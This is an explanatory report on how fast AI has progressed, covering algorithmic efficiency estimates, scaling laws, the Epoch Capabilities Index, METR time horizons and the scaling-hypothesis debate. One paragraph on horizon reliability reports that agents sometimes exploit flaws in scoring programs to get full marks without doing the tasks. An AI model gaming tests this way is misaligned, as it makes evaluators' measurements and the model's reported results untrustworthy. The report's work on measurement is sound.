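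A comparison of two OpenAI models gives some support to a rate of several times a year. The small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Epoch AI calculates from the difference that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the survey and worked on both language-model studies above, puts the current rate at about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

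### Why the estimates differ

The measured pace of progress can depend on how difficult the performance target is. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found almost the same pace at AlexNet's accuracy as at a much higher level, but the target matters more for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, with the LSTM, the standard design before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so a researcher who picks the harder target will report faster progress.

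Efficiency gains also depend on whether a developer is reaching a level of performance for the first time or catching up with it. Latecomers can use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and used 3% of that model's training compute. Distillation can't produce the first model at a new level, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. An estimate of 16-fold a year for catching up therefore can't be used to predict how much compute a leading developer will need to reach the next level.

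Measuring efficiency gains only from the first system to reach a capability can also understate progress, because it leaves out the inventions that made the capability possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a game-playing network from 2013, if only made larger, might have needed over 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to match its play at Go.

Researchers have estimated that the cost of running, rather than training, a model of a given quality falls by a factor of 3 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of this decline to the distillation of better and better large models into small ones, so the decline is weak evidence about the cost of training the large ones. Reasoning models, by contrast, need less pre-training but make each answer more expensive.

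### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate for language models implies that efficiency grew about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. Most of the replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

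The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient at that level of error. Even with generous allowances for methods that weren't tested, such as better data, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and subtracted the error that no model could remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining error by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. Because the transformer improves faster, the extra compute an LSTM needs to match it grows with scale.

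Correcting how developers divided their compute had a similar effect. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most additional compute into larger networks rather than more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla and found that developers should increase both equally, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. This imbalance wastes little compute in moderately sized models but much more in very large ones.

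Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level of notable models in 2023. They put the total gain since 2012 at about 3,360-fold. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold. Spread over eleven years, the two totals give

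at 10^16 FLOP: 20^(1/11) ≈ 1.3 times a year

at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP: 3,360^(1/11) ≈ 2.1 times a year

Both lines cover the same dates and inventions, so the yearly growth in efficiency depends on how much compute a developer has. For a developer with little compute, efficiency grew more slowly than Moore's law, which is 1.4 times a year. Between the two compute levels, each tenfold increase in compute raised the efficiency gain about 2.3-fold.

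Algorithmic efficiency can appear to grow exponentially for years without any new ideas. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if a developer keeps using one modern transformer design and quadruples its training compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. Its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all. This kind of growth would stop if compute stopped growing.

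The total of 3,360 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments that used at most roughly 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 level. If the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would fall to 485 or rise to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range of the experiments, so the central finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

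### How much of the gain comes from data

The scale-dependent share could be even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They counted a fixed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies in which this gain also grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP in the other, so its size is far from settled.

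Scale can't explain all of the progress, however. In a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Ho pointed out that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. By the figures above, even three times GPT-4's compute, more than most leading models had used, would raise the gain from older inventions by only about 50%. Ho thinks better data is a likelier explanation for the recent progress.

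Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do, and they spend billions of dollars on this data. Millidge also saw signs that methods, including reinforcement learning and new network designs, were beginning to matter more again.

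Patel and Han (2026) tested the question by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text, which came from web pages linked on Reddit, with a carefully filtered 2025 collection improved efficiency 12-fold. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold.

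When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The measured rate is well below a factor of 3 a year, partly because some gains appear only at scale and so don't show up in small models. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts.

Data quality may matter less in larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering leaves it with too little training data. One study that Forethought cites found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The supply of web pages to filter is also limited, so developers can't keep improving efficiency this way indefinitely.

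The cost of training Karpathy's nanochat, a small model with public code, provides a check on estimates of efficiency growth. Nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better training methods and 2.5 to software that uses the chips more efficiently. Only the data and methods reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, which means that efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. This is close to what Patel and Han measured, but Byrnes has no experience of training language models and presents the breakdown as a guess.

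Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some gains that also appear in estimates of compute. If a company buys more chips and its engineers then work out how to keep them all in use, training compute rises, so also counting the engineers' work as algorithmic progress would count it twice.

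### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine compute and efficiency into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, with 300,000 times more compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

For a more recent example, suppose that training compute grows about 3.6 times a year, the pace expected once training runs stop getting longer, and that efficiency grows 3.0 times a year. With the unrounded compute figure of 3.57, effective compute grows by

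3.57 × 3.0 ≈ 10.7 times a year

and doubles every 3.5 months. Efficiency contributes almost half of this growth on a logarithmic scale, but it is by far the less certain of the two factors. With the 2025 estimate of 6 times a year, effective compute would grow 21-fold a year, and with Patel and Han's 1.57 it would grow less than 6-fold. An error in this factor can shift a long-range forecast by years, as happened with Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast, which set it too low.

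Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent. If much of the efficiency gain comes from scale, slower growth in compute would reduce both factors, and a forecaster who lowered only the compute factor would still overestimate growth. Slower growth in compute could also make new methods harder to find, because researchers can see the value of some methods only in large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that, conversely, many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones.

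Forethought notes that the same argument also allows for faster progress. If each new level of compute makes different methods worthwhile, the methods that become useful at future scales could be better or worse than the transformer was, and past rates of progress are little help in predicting which. Gains from better data might also continue without larger training runs. The efficiency factor would probably fall if compute stopped growing, but existing experiments are too small to show by how much.

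## Whether capabilities have grown exponentially

Effective compute has probably grown about tenfold a year. Models have improved a great deal over the same period, but whether they have improved exponentially depends on the scale. For the same models, progress follows S-curves in benchmark percentages, a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and an exponential in the length of the tasks they can finish.

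### How much error a tenfold increase in compute removes

When researchers train many models of different sizes, they find that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. The simplest scaling law for this is a power law:

error = a × C^(−α)

The formula for the error is aC^(−α), where C is the training compute, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the error falls. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that α was about 0.05 for language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11%. Halving the error requires 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, which takes 8.6 years if compute grows fivefold a year.

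Subtracting the error that no model could remove gives a larger exponent. The 19% cut that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer corresponds to an exponent of 0.09. With either exponent, exponential growth in compute produces small, steady reductions in error, about 8% a year with the lower one.

A small drop in prediction error from five times the compute can still reflect a significant gain in capability, because the error is averaged over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Learning long division barely changes a model's average error on web text, where few tokens depend on it.

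Small improvements in reliability at each step can also let a model finish much longer jobs. If a model has probability ε of making a mistake it can't recover from at each step, its chance of finishing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. With a 1% risk per step, it finishes a 69-step job half the time. With a 0.5% risk, it finishes a 138-step job half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the length of job it finishes half the time. But no scaling law gives ε from prediction error, so researchers have to test models on actual tasks.

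### Why benchmark scores flatten

MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, came out in September 2020. GPT-3 got 44% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 25%. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023, and by the end of 2024 the leading models all scored around 90%. Because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, scores had little room left to rise, so the benchmark was useful for about four years. GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine, was useful for about two. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, and the best models passed 90% in late 2025.

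Scores on benchmarks like MMLU can't exceed 100%, so they follow something like an S-curve, and their flattening near the top is not evidence that models have stopped improving. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the odds of a correct answer on MMLU rose from 0.8:1 to about 6.4:1, an eightfold gain in under three years.

Each benchmark also covers only a short period. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers keep replacing saturated tests with harder ones whose scores aren't comparable, so there is no long series to extrapolate. High scores don't guarantee usefulness either. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

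### A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI joins many short series into a long one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score built from nearly 40 benchmarks, using the method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. Each model has a capability q, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

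score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(q − d)))

This is an S-curve in q. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Software then fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known results. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one put the two on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after the old benchmark is saturated.

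The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A specialised model can get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. These are some of the models that set records:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
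| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the top score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, compared periods instead of model types and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The earlier rate is less reliable because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, according to that analysis.

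A straight line is what the inputs would lead one to expect. In the original units of Ho and colleagues, the leading models improve by about 0.6 a year. With fivefold growth in compute, their estimates for compute (0.168) and for better algorithms and data (0.297) give a yearly gain of

0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297 ≈ 0.57

The agreement isn't independent evidence, because all of these numbers come from the same set of models.

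Progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

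METR also listed reasons for doubt, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

The public index shows no comparable jump. When Epoch AI updated its charts on the day METR's report came out, it still described the trend since 2024 as a single line rising 14 points a year. One likely reason is that, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic was partly catching up. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the leader in November 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Over those months Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.5 points, while the overall record rose by 9.4. METR's figure also includes unreleased models,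 which the public index can't include.

### An exponential in METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR first times people doing the tasks, which come from three collections and range from single steps of a few seconds to research problems that take an expert a full day. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and work through many steps, then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

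Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/b). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply that b is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

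The 50% horizon has grown enormously. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the record-setting models lie close to a straight line, but its slope depends on where the line starts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave these doubling times:

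| Models released from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200 days | 3.5 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The slowest of these rates gives 12-fold growth over two years, and the fastest gives almost 300-fold. Trends that start later have shorter doubling times because recent growth has been faster, and a line that begins in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. The shortest doubling time is also based on the fewest models. Akimov reports in *AGI Progress Journal* that after METR added results from February 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 123 days, with a range of 100 to 149. The most defensible figure for the recent past is a doubling about every four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

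### How one record can be both linear and exponential

Models that score higher on the ECI also have longer time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points go with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Written as a formula, with k as a constant, it is

80% horizon = k × 2^(ECI/5)

If the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the horizon multiplies by 2^(14/5), or about 7, and doubles every 4.3 months. That is close to METR's own recent figures, so the linear rise in the ECI and the exponential rise in the horizon describe the same progress.

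Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and the horizon doubles with every 5 points. Going from 150 to 155 adds half an hour, while going from 160 to 165 adds two hours. Both are 5-point gains on the ECI, but the second matters more to a company that wants to hand over half a day's work, because it raises the horizon from two hours to four.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth accelerated on both scales in 2024, by 90% on the ECI in April and by 40% on METR's horizon in October. Faster linear growth on the ECI corresponds to a shorter doubling time for the horizon, but the difference between 90% and 40% shows that the conversion is only approximate.

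### How reliable the horizon estimates are

The highest estimates are the least reliable, because METR has had few long tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

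Noise in the newest model's estimate matters less for the trend, which draws on years of earlier results. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and remeasured 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But a claim that progress sped up in the past few months depends on the newest estimates, which are the noisiest.

The human times are also uncertain. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed too few people and that its sample was unrepresentative. The forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for these problems. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10%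 in every version. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

A bias that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but couldn't test this because METR has not released the necessary data.

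In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty at all, because different things are hard for people and machines, and a task can take a person hours because it involves a lot of typing. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) test this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating from the data how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

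This weakens the claim that the horizon has grown along one steady exponential, but it doesn't explain away the recent speed-up. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes), and most of that gain was in the easy stretch. It then grew 18-fold in only 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, beyond the easy stretch. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, progress sped up by more than the horizons alone suggest.

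Cheating also affects the results. An agent sometimes finds a flaw in the scoring program and gets full marks without doing the work, and METR has to decide whether to count that as a success. Suppose a model completes half of all eight-hour tasks without cheating, and counting cheating as success multiplies its odds of success by 1.5 at every task length. Its success rate on eight-hour tasks rises to 60%, and with b at 0.8, its 50% horizon rises from 8 hours to about 13. The choice of scoring rule also changes the doubling time if newer models cheat more often, but not if the rate of cheating is constant.

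Many users need a model to succeed more than half the time, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to them. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, about a fifth as long for GPT-5. Even Witkin accepts that the two have grown at similar rates, as they must if b stays roughly constant. They can still diverge for a time, as in late 2025, when the 50% record jumped with Claude Opus 4.5 while the 80% record stayed near half an hour.

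### Results outside tidy software tasks

METR's tasks are unlike most office work. A program scores them, the agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin acknowledges that METR states these limits itself. Developers also train reasoning models on tasks that software can check, so the benchmark covers the kind of work on which models would be expected to improve fastest.

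*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

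OpenAI has published agents' success rates on its own researchers' work, which is closer to ordinary use. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

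Naam concludes from OpenAI's data and a similar chart by Google that the well-known trend lines are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the ECI are more than 30 times as long. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

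METR's formula helps to explain how OpenAI's success rates could rise so much while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, the curve through OpenAI's figures gives

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the two points used to draw the curve, and researchers may have given agents different kinds of work by October. But it suggests that one horizon can grow exponentially while the other barely grows, which matters to anyone who can't check every result.

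The growth rate also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them do so. GPT-5.5 then had a 50% horizon of only about three minutes. The horizon had still grown exponentially since 2019, but it doubled roughly once a year, a third of the usual speed.

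METR has also tried measuring AI capability in dollars, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget up to which an AI agent gets more improvement for the money than human experts do. METR measured it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 of human work. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Growth from $0 can't be expressed as a yearly multiple, so it will take several more generations of models to show whether the expenditure horizon grows exponentially.

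### Revenue and adoption

Revenue avoids the problem of choosing a scale. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion a year later and more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. It grew slightly more than threefold a year, doubling about every seven months. The series is short, though, and starts from a small base, when rapid growth is easiest.

The share of firms that use AI has risen much more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business use, which raised the reported share to nearly 20% even though firms had not suddenly changed what they were doing. Like a benchmark score, this share can't exceed 100%.

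Revenue can grow faster than adoption because existing customers use AI more heavily. OpenAI's staff are an extreme case. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, about twice as much as in September. An adoption survey would have counted OpenAI as one firm using AI in both months.

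## The argument that learning machines left only engineering and scale

People who expect these trends to continue often rely on an argument about the state of the science. They hold that researchers have already made the hard discovery, which was how to get machines to learn, and that companies can buy or build most of what remains. The argument has four premises:

1. General learning methods work across many tasks, so researchers don't need a new theory for each one.
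2. The results improve predictably as compute and data grow.
3. Developers can buy or build more compute and data.
4. The obstacles that come up on the way yield to engineering.

If all four hold, the main risk to further progress is a shortage of money, chips or engineering skill, not a missing scientific idea. If one of them fails, progress could stall while budgets were still rising, and no one could predict the stall from a chart of inputs. The dispute is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

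### From Turing's child machine to the scaling hypothesis

The mathematician Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and called the problem "mainly one of programming". He expected engineering to advance far enough, guessed that about 10^9 binary digits of storage would do, and thought machines were probably fast enough already. Programming was the bottleneck. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so by his estimate 60 people would need 50 years:

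60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

and that was only if they threw nothing away. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then educating it.

Turing's argument differs from the modern one in two ways. He treated hardware as the easy part and underestimated how much a learning machine would need. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-3's parameters alone take up 2.8 × 10^12 binary digits, 2,800 times his figure. He also thought the science was unfinished. He warned that nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, and he compared the search for one to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

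By 2019 researchers had decades of experience with that search. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) concluded from this experience that general methods which exploit growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks with even less built-in knowledge then did better still. Sutton argues that researchers plan as if compute were fixed, so they build in knowledge that helps at first but gets in the way once compute becomes far more plentiful, which takes slightly longer than a typical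 project.

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, the essayist Gwern turned this lesson into a forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The "strong" scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design they can keep enlarging, they need only train ever larger networks on enough varied data to get more sophisticated behaviour. The "weak" one, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind, and that large amounts of compute help them search for it. Gwern also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that large neural networks took so long to succeed because researchers lacked data, compute and "conviction", even though the ideas already existed.

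Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the argument bluntly in a September 2024 essay: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" (quoted in Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). His evidence was that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*). In June 2025, Altman claimed in *The Gentle Singularity* that the least likely part of the work was over. He wrote that the insights behind GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3 "will take us very far", which is a weaker claim than saying no further insights are needed.

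Dario Amodei describes a steady flow of discoveries instead. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei says every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. Many of these methods reduce compute by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2, and occasionally one by 10. Eight of the smallest would together give a factor of 1.2^8, or about 4.3, close to the yearly gain he guessed. On this view, companies always need research, but they can budget for it because they rarely depend on any single idea.

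### Which general method?

Sutton's cases are good evidence that general methods beat hand-built ones, but much weaker evidence that researchers have already found the right general method. The hidden Markov model, the statistical method that won in speech recognition, was fairly general and made good use of compute, yet researchers eventually dropped it for neural networks. Someone who argued in the 1980s that speech recognition needed only more compute would have been right that compute mattered, but would have missed the need for a better method.

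Modern networks also contain some human knowledge. Sutton acknowledges that image networks have convolution built in. They apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

Gwern's answer is that a better design mostly saves compute. Recurrent networks, the older family to which the LSTM belongs, would probably have worked too, and the transformer's advantage is mainly efficiency. The 352-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues estimated puts a price on that advantage. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a field without the transformer would have had to wait

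log 352 / log 5 ≈ 3.6 years

longer for the same result. The figure is only as good as their extrapolation, but it does show that a missing idea and a shortage of compute can have the same effect. While an old method keeps improving with scale, the lack of a better one means a delay of some years, though a costly one. Once the old method stops improving, no budget is large enough.

### Predictable errors and unpredictable abilities

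The claim that results improve predictably has the best measurements behind it, but most of them measure prediction error. Gwern's essay gives the usual argument for why lower error should bring intelligence. A program that guesses the characters of English text at random needs 8 bits of information per character to correct its guesses. Learning how often each letter occurs brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the program's sentences start to make sense, and people get to about 0.7.

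Gwern argues that a model learns most of what we call understanding while removing the last fraction of a bit of prediction error per character, because by then it has learned everything easier. Getting "he" and "she" right throughout a text reduces the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering which people in a story have died reduces it by even less. So a model that predicted text as well as a person would have had to learn causes, motives and logic.

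Gwern never found this fully convincing, and listed ways it could fail. There might not be enough text to teach such rare skills, or a model might use its capacity to memorise more facts. The design might also stop improving well short of human level. A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, sets out the enthusiasts' argument, beginning with the premise that error will keep falling without new concepts. It predicted that larger models would write text that sounds like abstract reasoning but would remain weaker at such reasoning than at other skills. That forecast has failed for mathematics and programming, though this took a new kind of training as well as larger models.

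Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cut its error score from 1.73 to 1.24. But he could not tell what the resulting model would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who could. The ECI has since made overall capability easier to extrapolate, but its growth rate changed in 2024, and it doesn't predict particular abilities.

Predictable gains can also be expensive. Altman's essay *Three Observations* (2025) states that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, and the argument depends heavily on investors continuing to pay.

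### Data that money may not buy

Companies can order more chips, but some kinds of data may not exist until people use a product. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who wrote Bio Anchors, debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan argued that an agent that books travel will meet failures nobody can foresee, and has to learn from them inside real organisations doing real work. Cotra added that people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime. A wrong booking also costs the customer money, whereas a weak paragraph in a research summary does little harm. Narayanan thinks this is why research tools became useful before shopping agents did.

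Cotra replied that a model might not need that data. If training on games, code and simulated tasks transfers well to messy real ones, developers can produce most of the data they need themselves. Narayanan accepted this as a fair test and said that strong transfer would count against his view. But transfer is hard to measure, because researchers have to know what the model trained on, and companies don't publish that.

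They also agreed on an experiment in which a small team would build an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but only slowly and at great expense because it checked everything three times. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time he had seen nothing to suggest that more compute without new innovations could make agents reliable.

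Narayanan's point is about how fast AI can progress as well as whether it can. Developers can accumulate experience from real use, but those that need it will progress only as fast as their customers provide it, however fast they build data centres. This would break the exponential trend even if progress required no new ideas.

### When an obstacle counts as engineering

Gwern complained in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that researchers had first scoffed at GPT-3 as a colossal waste and then, once it had succeeded, dismissed its results as "just engineering". Defenders of scaling face a related problem. If people classify an obstacle as an engineering problem only after someone has overcome it, no obstacle can count against the claim that engineering can overcome obstacles.

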